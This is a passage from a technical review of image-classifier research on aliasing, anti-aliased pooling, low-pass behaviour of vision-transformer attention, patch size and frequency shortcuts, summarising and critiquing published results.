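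*Frequency Pooling* (Zhendong Zhang, 2021) takes the Fourier transform of the map, keeps only the frequencies that the smaller map can hold, and transforms the result back. To halve a 32-by-32 map, the method keeps the central 16-by-16 block of coefficients, which contains the lowest frequencies. Zhang proves that no other aliasing-free method gives a lower squared error when the small map is enlarged again and compared with the original. He also proves that shifting the input shifts the enlarged output by the same amount. This second proof covers only a single pooling step on maps that wrap around at the edges, and it fails when a network stacks several such steps.

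On a 200-class subset of ImageNet, frequency pooling and BlurPool gave a ResNet-50 nearly the same accuracy and consistency. When the convolutions also wrapped around at the edges, frequency pooling was clearly more consistent (91.0% against 87.8%). Zhang cut the spectrum further on CIFAR-100. A ResNet-18 that kept half of the frequencies in each direction reached 73.9% accuracy. Keeping a quarter reduced accuracy to 62.6% but left consistency at about 57%, so the extra frequencies helped classification without making the network less stable.

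FrequencyLowCut (FLC) pooling is essentially the same operation. Grabinski, Jung and colleagues (2022) developed it in *FrequencyLowCut Pooling* to protect networks against adversarial attacks. It changed little with ordinary training on CIFAR-10, and they conclude that removing aliasing is not enough to make a network robust.

The large effect appeared when they trained the network on adversarial images from FGSM, a fast attack that changes the pixels in a single step. Such training often leads to catastrophic overfitting, in which the network resists the one-step attack but not stronger ones. An ordinary 18-layer network overfitted in this way, classifying 90% of the FGSM images correctly but none of the images from AutoAttack, a standard set of stronger attacks. Accuracy under AutoAttack was only 0.06% with BlurPool but 36.7% with FLC pooling, although FLC pooling lowered accuracy on clean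 images by six points. On CIFAR-100, the ordinary network did not suffer catastrophic overfitting, and FLC pooling raised accuracy under AutoAttack only from 11.1% to 15.4%. Much of the benefit on CIFAR-10 therefore comes from preventing catastrophic overfitting.

A sharp cut in the spectrum leaves ripples beside edges, like those in Jo and Bengio's low-pass test images. To reduce them, Grabinski, Keuper and Keuper (2023), in *Fix your downsampling ASAP!*, modify FLC pooling by multiplying the coefficients by a Hamming window before cropping. The window is a smooth curve that peaks at the lowest frequencies and falls as frequency increases. They call the modified method ASAP, for aliasing and spectral artifact-free pooling.

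The table compares each method with a standard network after ordinary training. The CIFAR-10 row uses the PGD attack, and the ImageNet rows for FLC pooling and ASAP use APGD, an adaptive version of PGD. Both attacks could change each pixel by at most 1/255 of the brightness range.

| Method and test | Clean accuracy | Accuracy on corrupted images | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| BlurPool, ResNet-50, ImageNet | 76.16% → 77.04% | 39.4% → 41.9% | Not tested |
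| Frequency pooling, ResNet-50, 200 ImageNet classes | 74.44% → 76.05% | Not tested | Not tested |
| FLC pooling, 18-layer ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 95.08% → 94.66% | 74.4% → 74.7% | 7.15% → 10.00% |
| FLC pooling, ResNet-50, ImageNet | 75.85% → 77.13% | 40.8% → 50.5% | 0.07% → 0.53% |
| ASAP, ResNet-50, ImageNet | 75.85% → 77.12% | 40.8% → 50.8% | 0.07% → 0.67% |

Richard Zhang tested BlurPool against only one adversary, which could shift the image but not change its pixels. Without adversarial training, FLC pooling and ASAP leave an ImageNet network almost defenceless against adversarial attacks. ASAP is only slightly better than FLC pooling, and neither suits every network. On ImageNet, each lowered the clean accuracy of MobileNet-v2, a small CNN for phones, by about 4.5 points.

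The ten-point gains on corrupted images need particular caution because Grabinski and colleagues used pretrained weights for the standard networks but trained the FLC and ASAP versions themselves, once per architecture. Training details alone can make a big difference. On the usual scale for corruption error, where lower is better, the published figure for a standard ResNet-50 is 76.7, but Vasconcelos and colleagues got 71.2 by training one for longer, with no added blurs. In their fairest comparison, between two networks trained equally long with the same random alterations to the images, adding blurs lowered the error from 67.4 to 65.5. This modest improvement is probably a better guide to the effect of aliasing.

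### Trained networks alias heavily

Ribeiro and Schön (2021), in *How Convolutional Neural Networks Deal with Aliasing*, tested whether training teaches a CNN to filter its own feature maps, which would make these remedies unnecessary. In a ResNet-34 trained on ImageNet, they compared the spectrum of each feature map just before and just after subsampling. They counted a frequency in the smaller map as aliased if a higher frequency from the larger map contributed substantially to it. On average, roughly half of the frequency components were aliased. In most of these, several frequencies had been added together, which makes the originals harder to recover.

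The network still classified 73% of the test images correctly. Aliasing was about as common in the images it got right as in those it got wrong, and attacks increased aliasing only slightly. Ribeiro and Schön conclude that aliasing has little to do with whether the network classifies an image correctly, and that it doesn't seem to be the main weakness that attacks exploit.

They suggest that the network can recover the lost distinctions by comparing channels, and the 16-value row shows how. Suppose one channel copies the row and another copies it shifted by one position. After subsampling, the first channel can't distinguish one cycle from seven. In the second channel, the two waves have opposite signs:

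$$\cos\left(\frac{2\pi(2m+1)}{16}\right)=-\cos\left(\frac{2\pi\cdot 7(2m+1)}{16}\right)$$

A later layer that receives both channels can therefore distinguish the waves. Together, the two channels contain all 16 original values.

An experiment with artificial waves supports this explanation. Ribeiro and Schön trained networks to identify which of 400 wave patterns a noisy 32-by-32 image contained. ResNets that subsampled twice outperformed fully connected networks that never subsampled. Adding channels helped when the noise was stronger, but adding layers didn't. A 20-layer ResNet reached 99.2% accuracy even though more than half of its components were aliased. Aliasing inside a CNN therefore doesn't necessarily destroy fine detail, so a high-frequency cue may still be available to the network after several rounds of subsampling.

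Training also does little to discourage aliasing. *An Effective Anti-Aliasing Approach for Residual Networks* (2020) raises the possibility that training does not reward a network for learning blurring filters, even when it can learn them. This fits one of Richard Zhang's tests on CIFAR-10, in which he started from his five-point blur and let training adjust the weights. Accuracy held, but consistency fell from 98.4% to 97.3%.

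Grabinski and colleagues reported in earlier work that adversarially robust networks show less aliasing than ordinary ones. This doesn't necessarily contradict Ribeiro and Schön, because the two groups made different comparisons. Ribeiro and Schön compared images within one network, so they couldn't tell whether training the network without aliasing would have changed which features it learned. Grabinski and colleagues compared different networks, and robust training may have changed both the features and the amount of aliasing.

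### Does less aliasing mean fewer shortcuts?

Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest two ways aliasing could harm a classifier. It could corrupt useful features before the network learns them, or the network could learn brittle correlations that depend on the aliasing and fail on images with a different spectrum. In the second case, aliasing would be a direct source of spurious features.

The anti-aliasing papers measured accuracy on ordinary and altered test sets, so they provide only indirect evidence about whether anti-aliasing changes a network's reliance on fine-grained shortcuts. A direct test would plant a fine-grained cue in the training images, train networks with and without anti-aliasing, and then remove the cue or attach it to the wrong class. Caro and colleagues planted such cues to compare kernel sizes, and the same images would work for testing pooling.

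If an anti-aliased network lost less accuracy than a standard one when fine detail was removed, that would be indirect evidence that it relies less on that detail. Vasconcelos and colleagues divided the spectrum into 16 bands and removed one band at a time from the test images. Their anti-aliased network was more accurate than the standard one whichever band was removed. But it was also 0.4 points more accurate on complete images, and a gain across the whole spectrum looks more like a general improvement in classification than a shift from fine to coarse features.

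Tests on corrupted images give conflicting evidence about whether blur filters make networks rely less on fine detail. A network that did so should lose less accuracy on blurred images. In Richard Zhang's ResNet-50, the five-point filter reduced the average error by 4.4 percentage points on the three kinds of noise but by only 1.4 on the four kinds of blur, compared with 0.9 on clean images. The filter seems to have mostly averaged out the noise. In the matched comparison by Vasconcelos and colleagues, filtering left the average error on noise unchanged but lowered the error on blur. The results might differ because the filters used by Vasconcelos and colleagues come before the ReLU and so can remove fine detail that BlurPool would keep, but the two groups also trained their networks differently.

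Sketches, paintings and sculptures come closer to the zebra problem, because they keep an object's shape and change its texture. On ImageNet-R, a collection of such pictures, anti-aliasing raised a ResNet-50's accuracy from 24.4% to 25.2%, while BlurPool lowered it to 24.1%. The network also gained 0.8 points from anti-aliasing on ordinary ImageNet photographs. If anti-aliasing had removed an important texture shortcut, we would expect a bigger gain on ImageNet-R than on photographs.

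The evidence for greater stability is much stronger. In the CIFAR-10 experiments with FLC pooling and ordinary training, consistency under shifts rose from 86.5% to 94.5%, while accuracy on corrupted images rose by only 0.3 points. In a later experiment with ASAP's training settings, FLC pooling raised accuracy on corrupted images by 2.7 points in the same kind of network, so the 0.3-point gain is uncertain.

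The stripe example suggests that the effect on shortcuts depends on the cue. Imagine that two cameras leave the same alternating trace, but one starts with a light column and the other with a dark one. Plain subsampling gives $a$ for one camera and $-a$ for the other, so a network could easily tell them apart. With a ReLU followed by a blur, both traces give $a/2$ and the difference disappears. If only one camera leaves a trace, though, its pictures give $a/2$ and the other camera's give 0, so the cue remains and no longer depends on where the trace falls. A zebra's stripes are more like this second case, since they identify the animal wherever exactly they fall.

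## Attention, patch size and input resolution

A standard vision transformer coarsens an image only once, when cutting it into patches. Attention layers then pass information between the tokens by averaging them, which smooths out their differences. The finest detail of a photograph lies inside each token, so this smoothing doesn't establish that transformers are poor at using fine detail, although several papers conclude that they are.

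### Why attention smooths

An attention layer computes a score $P_{ij}$ for each pair of tokens from their contents. A function called softmax turns the scores into weights:

$$A_{ij}=\frac{e^{P_{ij}}}{\sum_k e^{P_{ik}}}$$

Each new token $i$ is the sum of all the tokens $j$, weighted by $A_{ij}$. (A learned matrix called the value projection first transforms every token, which we can ignore for now.) The weights are positive and add up to 1, so a new token's value in any channel lies between the lowest and highest of the old ones. This averaging can't sharpen the input the way a convolution can when its kernel contains negative weights.

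In the simplest case, each token keeps a share $1-a$ of itself and takes the rest equally from all $n$ tokens:

$$A=(1-a)\,I+\frac{a}{n}\,\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^T$$

Here $I$ is the identity matrix and $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of $n$ ones. Each layer preserves the average over all tokens and multiplies every token's difference from that average by $1-a$. With $a=0.2$, the differences shrink to 80% of their original size after one layer and to $0.8^{12}$, or about 7%, after twelve layers, the depth of ViT-B.

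This kind of averaging weakens coarse and fine patterns at the same rate, whether the pattern is a slow change from the top of the picture to the bottom or a checkerboard of tokens. Attention that reaches only neighbouring tokens weakens fine patterns faster. If each token in a row of 14 that wraps around gives a weight of ½ to itself and ¼ to each neighbour, then after twelve layers a wave with one cycle across the row keeps 54% of its amplitude, and a wave with three cycles keeps 0.3%.

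### The low-pass theorem

Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2022), in *Anti-Oversmoothing in Deep Vision Transformers via the Fourier Domain Analysis*, prove that repeated attention smooths whatever the scores are. (This is a different group from the one that studied zebras.) For one channel, let $z$ be the list of token values, $D[z]$ its constant part and $H[z]$ everything else. Then

$$\lim_{t\to\infty}\frac{\|H[A^t z]\|}{\|D[A^t z]\|}=0$$

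The proof uses the Perron–Frobenius theorem. Because the weights are positive and each row adds up to 1, attention preserves a constant pattern, and every other pattern shrinks when we apply the same attention matrix repeatedly. The result strictly needs an input that doesn't average out to zero, since otherwise there is no constant part to dominate. Wang and colleagues extend it to stacks of layers with different attention matrices, as in real transformers.

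"High-frequency" here means everything except the constant part, so even the broad difference between sky and ground is high-frequency. The theorem therefore doesn't imply that fine patterns fade before coarse ones.

Wang and colleagues also bound how much of $H$ can survive a single layer. The bound is a factor of

$$\|W_V\|\sqrt{\frac{n\,e^{2\alpha}}{e^{2\alpha}+n-1}}$$

where $\alpha$ is the largest score in magnitude and $\|W_V\|$ is the most that the value projection can stretch a token. The square root is never below 1 and can approach $\sqrt n$, which is 14 for 196 tokens. When all the scores are zero, attention is a plain average that removes every difference between tokens, yet the bound still allows the differences to survive in full. It guarantees shrinkage only if the value projection itself shrinks the tokens enough.

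Real transformer blocks also have a residual connection, which adds the layer's input back to its output. If the value projection in the simple example multiplies a channel by $v$, the block multiplies the constant part by $1+v$ and the differences by $1+v(1-a)$. The table uses $a=0.2$.

| Block | Constant part, per layer | Differences, per layer | Differences relative to constant part after 12 layers |
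|---|---|---|---|
| Attention alone | ×1 | ×0.8 | ×0.07 |
| With residual connection, $v=1$ | ×2 | ×1.8 | ×0.28 |
| With residual connection, $v=-0.5$ | ×0.5 | ×0.6 | ×8.9 |

A residual connection slows the smoothing. If the value projection is negative, the block subtracts part of the average from each token, which reverses the smoothing. Wang and colleagues argue that residual connections, multiple attention heads (several attention operations side by side) and feed-forward layers can only slow the smoothing, because they amplify all frequencies by the same factor, but the last row of the table is a counterexample. Feed-forward layers, which are small networks that process each token separately, don't amplify all frequencies equally either, because their activation functions can turn a small difference between two tokens into a large one.

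So the theorem describes a tendency of attention that training can counteract. Wang and colleagues split each attention matrix into a uniform average and a remainder, then multiply the remainder by $1+\omega$, where $\omega$ is learned. In the simple example, $\omega=0.25$ would cancel the smoothing exactly. This method and a related one raised the accuracy of several transformers by up to 1.1 points, which suggests that ordinary training leaves a little too much smoothing.

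### Measurements in trained networks

Park and Kim (2022), in *How Do Vision Transformers Work?*, took the Fourier transform of the feature maps in a trained vision transformer and measured the ratio of the amplitude at the highest frequency to the amplitude at zero frequency. Attention layers almost always reduced this ratio, except in the first few layers, where they increased it. Feed-forward layers increased it. In a ResNet, the convolutions tended to amplify high frequencies. Attention also reduced the variance between positions in the feature map, while convolutions and feed-forward layers increased it.

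Lee, Hur and colleagues (2025), in *Frequency-Aware Token Reduction for Efficient Vision Transformer*, found a similar decline in high frequencies with depth, though it was slower in the early layers. They attribute the slower decline to early attention layers connecting mostly adjacent tokens, much as a convolution does.

Park and Kim describe attention as a low-pass filter and convolution as a high-pass filter. Their measurements fit the description of attention well, except in the early layers. The description of convolution is a finding about trained networks, because a convolution can also blur its input. Feed-forward layers don't mix information from different positions, so their amplification of high frequencies probably comes largely from the activation function, which creates new frequencies.

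How far attention reaches may matter more than the use of attention itself. *Spectral-Adaptive Modulation Networks for Visual Perception* (Yun, Yoo and colleagues, 2025) treats tokens as the nodes of a graph and links the ones that a layer can combine. In 240 simulations on a 16-by-16 grid, small convolution kernels passed low frequencies and some middle and high ones, while large kernels and attention behaved like low-pass filters. The simulations used random weights, so they show a default from which training can depart. The paper's definition of frequency also depends on the links, so when attention links every token to every other, all non-constant patterns have the same frequency, just as they all shrink at the same rate in the simple example.

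In Park and Kim's experiments on CIFAR-100, restricting attention to windows of 5 by 5 tokens gave better results on both training and test images than attention over the full 8-by-8 grid. Windows of 3 by 3 gave a similar test error but were less robust to corruption. The advantage of attention therefore doesn't seem to come from connecting distant parts of the image. Park and Kim attribute it to the way attention weights adapt to each image.

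In one test, they added random noise to photographs, one narrow frequency band at a time, and found that low-frequency noise did more damage to a transformer and high-frequency noise did more damage to a ResNet. They infer that transformers classify by shape and CNNs by texture. The result is good evidence about which frequencies of noise each network is sensitive to, but the inference about shape and texture is doubtful, because the network Geirhos and colleagues trained on repainted images preferred shape and still did worse on low-pass images.

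### Detail inside a patch

With 16-pixel patches, a 224-pixel image becomes a 14-by-14 grid of tokens. This grid can represent at most seven cycles across the image, a period of 32 pixels, while the image itself can hold 112 cycles. A high-frequency pattern on the token grid is therefore quite coarse in the image. It might be the outline of a zebra's back, but narrow stripes would be finer.

Patterns with shorter periods lie mostly inside the patches. The patch embedding, a learned linear map, turns each patch's pixel values into a token. A colour patch 16 pixels wide contains $16\times16\times3=768$ values, and a ViT-B token also has 768 numbers, so the embedding can in principle keep every pixel value, although nothing forces it to.

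Suppose one channel of the embedding measures stripes by weighting the columns of a patch with alternating +1 and −1. If the finest possible stripes cover the whole image, every 16-pixel patch starts at the same point in the pattern, so every token has the same value in that channel. Attention preserves values that are constant across tokens. If these values have noise that is independent across patches, averaging all 196 tokens reduces the noise by a factor of 14, so smoothing across tokens makes the stripes a more reliable cue.

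The two cameras that leave opposite alternating traces would also remain easy to distinguish, because their tokens would have opposite values in the stripe channel. The result depends on patch width because aliasing occurs again, this time between pixels and tokens. If patches were 15 pixels wide, the pattern would start light in one patch and dark in the next, so the channel would alternate from token to token. Attention to neighbours would weaken this alternating signal unless an activation function rectified it first.

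The table shows what patch size changes in a 224-pixel image.

| Patch width | Tokens | Finest period on the token grid | Pixel values per patch | Pairs of tokens to compare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 pixels | 49 | 64 pixels | 3,072 | 2,401 |
| 16 pixels | 196 | 32 pixels | 768 | 38,416 |
| 8 pixels | 784 | 16 pixels | 192 | 614,656 |

Smaller patches have two effects on fine detail. Reducing patch size from 16 to 8 pixels moves patterns with periods between 16 and 32 pixels onto the token grid, where attention can smooth them but can also relate their positions. Smaller patches also need less compression. A ViT-B with 32-pixel patches must compress each patch from 3,072 values to 768, and training probably keeps the strongest components, which are coarse in photographs. We can't tell from the geometry alone which effect matters more.

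Input resolution can be chosen separately from patch size. A 448-pixel version of the same photograph gives a 28-by-28 grid of 16-pixel patches, and it can contain frequencies up to 224 cycles per image width if the original file had that much detail. Enlarging a small picture while keeping the patch size fixed adds tokens but no detail. Doubling both the image width and the patch width keeps the token grid the same, so any new detail falls within the patches.

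Some transformers also merge or drop tokens partway through to save computation. Averaging two tokens removes the difference between them but keeps any stripe value they share. Lee and colleagues follow a common scheme that removes 30% of the tokens at each of three layers, leaving about a third. They argue that existing token reduction methods lose high-frequency information, and propose keeping the tokens that contribute most to it and averaging the rest.

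To test this, they added noise to the quarter of tokens they ranked highest for high-frequency content, and separately to the quarter they ranked lowest. Noise in the first group reduced accuracy more. But their ranking subtracts the same constant, $1/n$, from the average attention each token receives, so it only ranks tokens by attention received. Noise in the most attended tokens would probably reduce accuracy more whatever frequencies they contained.

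### Experiments with patch size

In *FlexiViT*, Beyer, Izmailov and colleagues (2022) trained one set of weights to work with ten patch sizes, from 48 to 8 pixels, on 240-pixel images. At each training step, they picked a patch size at random and resized the embedding weights to fit. In one set of experiments, they trained the networks on ImageNet to imitate an existing transformer. The table gives the base-size network's accuracy on four test sets: ordinary ImageNet photographs; the sketches and paintings of ImageNet-R; ImageNet-V2, a newer collection of similar photographs; and ImageNet-A, a set of photographs chosen because they are hard for classifiers.

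| Patch width | ImageNet | ImageNet-V2 | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 pixels | 75.0% | 61.1% | 5.7% | 28.1% |
| 30 pixels | 81.6% | 69.7% | 11.4% | 33.0% |
| 16 pixels | 84.7% | 74.0% | 21.7% | 35.8% |
| 15 pixels | 84.7% | 74.3% | 22.7% | 36.7% |
| 8 pixels | 85.1% | 74.9% | 27.1% | 37.2% |

Smaller patches helped on every test set. Shrinking them from 16 to 8 pixels raised accuracy by only 0.4 points on ordinary photographs, but by 5.4 on ImageNet-A. Accuracy on ImageNet-R rose by 1.4 points, when it should have fallen if smaller patches had mainly made the network depend on fragile texture. The size of the ImageNet-R gain is uncertain, because 0.9 points of it appear when the patches shrink from 16 to 15 pixels. The small and large versions of the network show a similar jump.

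These results measure accuracy under distribution shift and don't show which image frequencies the network used. Smaller patches also require more computation. Among ordinary transformers of the same base size, Beyer and colleagues report 79.1% accuracy with 32-pixel patches and 85.6% with 8-pixel patches, but the 8-pixel model needs about 18 times as much computation. Smaller patches produce more tokens, which may help the network locate objects and compare their parts, whether or not it uses more fine detail.

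Another of their tests kept the number of tokens fixed at 784. They took a transformer trained with 8-pixel patches and resized the images and patches by the same factor. Accuracy stayed almost constant when they enlarged both and fell gradually when they shrank both. Shrinking removes fine detail without changing the token grid, so some of that detail was probably useful. The drop could also come partly from the resized patch embedding, which can match the original exactly only when the patches get larger.

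Beyer and colleagues also used the hybrid pictures from Geirhos and colleagues, and found that larger patches made the network more likely to choose shape over texture, mainly because it recognised fewer textures. Suppose a network names the shape in 30% of the pictures and the texture in 50%. Its shape bias, the percentage of these correct shape or texture answers that name the shape, is 37.5%. If it then names the texture in only 30% of the pictures, its shape bias rises to 50%, although it is no better at recognising shapes. Larger patches can therefore make a transformer look more human on this measure while reducing what it can recognise.

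Smaller patches sometimes perform worse. A single network that Beyer and colleagues used for 35 object detection tasks had an average precision of 16.2 with 30-pixel patches and 15.6 with 16-pixel patches. Choosing between the two sizes for each task gave 16.6. Park and Kim found that extremely small patches made a transformer less accurate, and they think this is because too few built-in constraints make training harder.

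### How much of the spectrum each layer retains

If attention removed fine image detail, that detail should be harder to recover from deeper layers. Kitessa and Zhao tested this on three pretrained transformers: two CLIP models and DINOv2, which learns from images without labels or text. They divided the spectrum of each greyscale image into 12 bands and calculated each band's share of the energy. They fitted linear models to predict these shares from each network's internal values, using 8,000 images for fitting and 2,000 for testing. The table gives the correlation between predicted and true shares on ImageNet, averaged over all bands.

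| Model | Patch embedding | Middle layer | Last layer | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, large, 14-pixel patches | 0.33 | 0.71 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| CLIP, base, 32-pixel patches | 0.26 | 0.76 | 0.57 | 0.56 |
| DINOv2, base | 0.38 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.51 |

The correlation peaked in the middle layers, where it was high for every frequency band, including the finest, and then fell by about a quarter on these images. The CLIP model with 32-pixel patches has only 49 tokens, which can't resolve periods shorter than 64 pixels, yet a linear model could estimate the energy of much finer waves from its middle layer. This supports the idea that the embedding preserves detail too fine for the token grid to resolve.

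Kitessa and Zhao attribute the low scores at the patch embedding to its small field of view and describe it as a low-pass filter. A simpler explanation is that energy depends on the squares of the pixel values, and a linear model can't compute these from the features used at this first stage. Those features are linear embeddings averaged over all patches, so the squares can't be recovered even if the individual tokens contain every pixel. The scores rise later, probably because activation functions turn stripes and edges into measures of their strength, as rectification does in a CNN.

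After the middle layers, the decline was roughly equal at all frequencies. At the output of DINOv2, where a single summary token replaces the average over patches, the additional loss was larger for low-to-middle frequencies than for high ones. If attention mainly removed fine image detail, we would expect high frequencies to decline most in both cases.

A network that represented only overall sharpness could score well on many frequency bands, because a blurry photograph has little energy in several bands at once. The test also doesn't show whether a classifier uses the information that a linear model can recover. The three models differ in size and training as well as patch width, so the higher middle-layer score with 32-pixel patches doesn't mean that larger patches preserve more detail.

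### Is weak use of fine detail a defect?

Bai, Yuan and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Vision Transformers by Revisiting High-frequency Components*, argue that transformers make too little use of fine detail and that this partly explains why they are hard to train. They compared a ViT-B with two ResNets trained with the same image augmentations. The ViT-B reached 82.0% accuracy on unfiltered ImageNet images, against 79.8% for ResNet-50 and 81.6% for ResNet-101. It was also more accurate than both ResNets on low-pass filtered images, but less accurate than both on high-pass filtered ones.

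The filters complicate this comparison. As printed, the formula for the low-pass filter keeps every wave that varies slowly in at least one direction, including the finest vertical stripes. This is probably a notation error, because such a filter wouldn't isolate coarse structure.

Several changes that improved transformers also raised their accuracy on high-pass images. Training a ViT-B to imitate a CNN increased its overall accuracy to 83.6%, and most of the gain seemed to come from better use of high frequencies. Three newer transformer designs, which add convolution-like operations or feature maps at several scales, matched ViT-B on low-pass images and beat it on high-pass ones.

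The results for altered training images fit the argument less well. Bai and colleagues compared three kinds of alteration. ViT-B scored 76.7% without any of them, 80.8% with CutMix, which pastes a piece of one image into another, and 78.8% with RandAugment, which applies random changes such as rotations and colour shifts. Of the three, RandAugment gave the best accuracy on high-pass images but the smallest gain in overall accuracy. Better use of fine detail can therefore accompany higher accuracy without being its main cause.

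Bai and colleagues then tried to correct the weakness directly with a method called HAT. For the first 200 of 300 epochs, they also trained the network on images with small adversarial changes, limited to 2/255 of the brightness range. In a test on ViT-B, they restricted these changes to different frequencies:

| Training of ViT-B | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|
| Without adversarial changes | 82.0% |
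| Low-frequency changes | 81.9% |
| High-frequency changes | 83.0% |
| Changes at all frequencies (HAT) | 83.2% |

Training against high-frequency changes improved accuracy on high-pass images. This is a little surprising, because such training penalises a network whose answers depend on small changes to fine detail. The network may have stopped using the most fragile fine patterns and learned sturdier ones, such as edges, that survive in a high-pass image. Bai and colleagues didn't test which features changed.

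HAT also improved accuracy on ImageNet-V2, from 71.0% to 72.6% for ViT-B and from 72.9% to 73.8% for Swin-B, a transformer that computes attention within windows. Both gains were larger than those on the original test set, so a network can get better at using fine detail without losing accuracy on new photographs. However, ImageNet-V2 is a mild distribution shift, and these results don't isolate the effect of using more high frequencies, because adversarial training can improve robustness in other ways.

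Access to fine detail can harm robustness to some image changes but not others. In Park and Kim's test, the transformer was more robust to high-frequency noise and the ResNet to low-frequency noise. Shortcuts need a separate test because ViT-B can also learn to classify images from a small set of frequencies, and lowering the input resolution can make it rely more on low ones. If HAT makes a camera's trace more usable, the network could become more accurate on photographs from the same cameras and less accurate on photographs from new ones.

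## Frequency shortcuts and what they do under distribution shift

The architecture experiments show how much fine detail a network can use, but not which frequencies it depends on to recognise a particular class. Wang and colleagues searched for those frequencies directly by looking for frequency shortcuts, which are small sets of frequencies that are enough to identify a class. Researchers have since found shortcuts at both low and high frequencies.

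### What a network learns first

Wang and colleagues started with artificial images of 32 by 32 pixels. They divided the spectrum into four bands, from coarse to fine, and made four datasets, each with a different special band. Every dataset had four classes:

| Class | Frequencies in its images |
|---|---|
| Single-band | Only the special band |
| Full-spectrum | All four bands |
| Three-band | Every band except the special one |
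| Patterned | Every band except the special one, plus eight fixed waves that no other class contains |

They trained a ResNet-18 on each dataset and calculated each class's F1-score over the first 500 training steps. This score is high only if the network finds most images of a class and seldom gives that label to other images. The single-band class generally scored highest in the earliest steps, followed by the patterned class, whether the special band was the coarsest, the finest or one in between. Three other CNNs also learned the single-band class first. The order therefore depended on how distinctive a class was rather than how low its frequencies were.

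This doesn't quite show that a network can learn high frequencies first. When the special band was the finest, only the single-band images lacked coarse waves, so the network could have recognised them by that absence.

Wang and colleagues tested the network on low-pass and high-pass copies of the ten-class photograph collection during the first 1,200 training steps. Precision was higher for zebras, whose pictures have strong middle and high frequencies, than for most other classes. Recall was higher for hummingbirds, whose pictures have less energy than the rest at almost every frequency. The hummingbird result may be partly an artefact, because filtering removes energy from every picture and so makes all of them more like hummingbird pictures.

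### Keeping 5% of the spectrum

To find the frequencies a trained network depends on, Wang and colleagues used this procedure for each class:

1. Remove a single frequency from the images of the class and record how much the network's loss (the error that training reduces) increases.
2. Repeat this for every frequency and rank the frequencies by the increase.
3. Keep the top 5% and delete everything else from all the test images, including those of other classes.
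4. Record the true-positive rate, which is the share of the class's own images that the network still labels correctly, and the false-positive rate, which is the share of other images that it assigns to the class.

A class counts as having a frequency shortcut if its true-positive and false-positive rates are both high. The false positives show that the frequencies can trigger the label when the object is absent.

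With only the top 5% of frequencies, the ResNet-18 correctly classified 80% of the zebras and 54% of the container ships, compared with 96% and 94% in complete images. Its false-positive rates rose from 0.2% to 12% for zebras and from 1.3% to 19% for ships. The test set has 50 pictures per class, so with the ship filter the network classified 27 ships correctly and mislabelled 85 other pictures as ships. It also correctly classified 80% of the Siamese cats, but with only 4% false positives, so these frequencies seem to contain information more specific to the cats. For six of the other seven classes, it correctly classified at most 14% of the images.

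The table shows how the result changed with training and architecture. AutoAugment and AugMix alter training images at random, and SIN adds repainted photographs like those of Geirhos and colleagues. VGG16 is an older CNN. Each cell gives the true-positive rate followed by the false-positive rate.

| Network | Accuracy on complete images | Zebra, top 5% | Container ship, top 5% | Siamese cat, top 5% |
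|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 92% | 80% / 12% | 54% / 19% | 80% / 4% |
| ResNet-18 with AutoAugment | 86% | 26% / 1% | 18% / 6% | 22% / 1% |
| ResNet-18 with AugMix | 90% | 16% / 1% | 88% / 24% | 34% / 3% |
| ResNet-18 with SIN | 92% | 6% / 0.2% | 6% / 6% | 98% / 55% |
| ResNet-50 | 86% | 16% / 5% | 70% / 23% | 42% / 4% |
| VGG16 | 91% | 6% / 5% | 70% / 42% | 66% / 4% |

Changing the training or the network mostly moved the shortcut to another class. AugMix weakened the zebra shortcut but strengthened the one for container ships. Training on repainted pictures, which makes texture less useful, produced a shortcut for Siamese cats that Wang and colleagues describe as shape-based. The larger ResNet-50 had a weaker zebra shortcut than the ResNet-18 but gained one for airliners, with 54% true positives and 22% false positives.

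Some of these conclusions depend on the 5% cut-off. With the top 10% of frequencies, the networks trained with AutoAugment, AugMix and SIN recognized between 64% and 68% of the zebras, with fewer than 5% false positives. They apparently needed somewhat more frequencies than the ordinary network, but could still recognize many zebras without most of the spectrum.

Wang and colleagues also tested a ViT-B, using the frequencies they had selected for the ResNet-18 trained with SIN. The transformer correctly classified 82% of the Siamese cats and 92% of the container ships, with false-positive rates of 22% and 25%. They conclude that shortcuts can transfer between architectures. Only the cat result supports this, because the ResNet-18 recognized just 6% of the ships from those frequencies. The ship result does show that a transformer can also label a class from a small part of the spectrum.

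### Horses, tabby cats and fishing vessels

The out-of-distribution test set, ImageNet-SCT, contains images in seven artistic styles and substitutes other classes for the original ones. Horses replace zebras, tabby cats replace Siamese cats, which have the same shape, and fishing vessels replace container ships, which have a similar texture. An answer counts as correct if it names the original class, so the correct answer for a horse is "zebra".

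The ResNet-18's average true-positive rate fell from 0.92 to 0.37. For horses, the rate was 0.03, or two of the 70 pictures. Wang and colleagues attribute the failure on horses to the stripe shortcut, which may have prevented the network from learning the zebra's shape.

Results from the other networks make this explanation less certain. The networks trained with AutoAugment and SIN had much weaker zebra shortcuts in the 5% test, but they recognised no horses. ResNet-50 did best, recognising four of 70. The search may have missed shortcuts in these networks, or horses may be hard to recognise for another reason. Every zebra in the training set had stripes, so the networks never had to classify a plain-coated animal as a zebra during training. The collection also contains an "ox" class, and in one example the network labelled a horse as an ox, a sensible mistake. The average also fell partly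 because the test changed the classes and the artistic styles at the same time.

Wang and colleagues also argue that a shortcut can make a network seem to generalise well if the new images still contain it. As evidence, they say the networks did better than average on tabby cats and fishing vessels. The ordinary ResNet-18 did better than average on fishing vessels (43%) but not on tabby cats (27%). It did best on fire trucks (61%), and they had found no shortcut for the related class, trailer trucks.

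A version of the test that keeps only the Siamese-cat frequencies supports the argument better. In it, the ResNet-18 trained with SIN labelled 93% of the tabby cats as cats, but also 74% of the pictures of other things. Testing on the cats alone would make the network appear to generalise very well.

### Searching for frequencies that work together

Removing one frequency at a time can miss a shortcut when several frequencies carry the same cue. Suppose a network recognises a ship from either of two waves, A or B. Removing only one of them hardly changes the loss, because the other is still there, so both get a low rank. A wave C that only makes the network slightly more confident would rank above both, even though the network could not recognise a ship from C alone.

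Wang, Veldhuis and Strisciuglio (2025), in *Do ImageNet-trained models learn shortcuts?*, avoid this problem by testing combinations:

1. Divide the spectrum into large square patches and make many random selections, each keeping 60% of the patches.
2. Filter training images with each selection and record the network's loss on every class.
3. For each class, keep the selections with the lowest loss, divide what remains into smaller patches, and sample 60% again.

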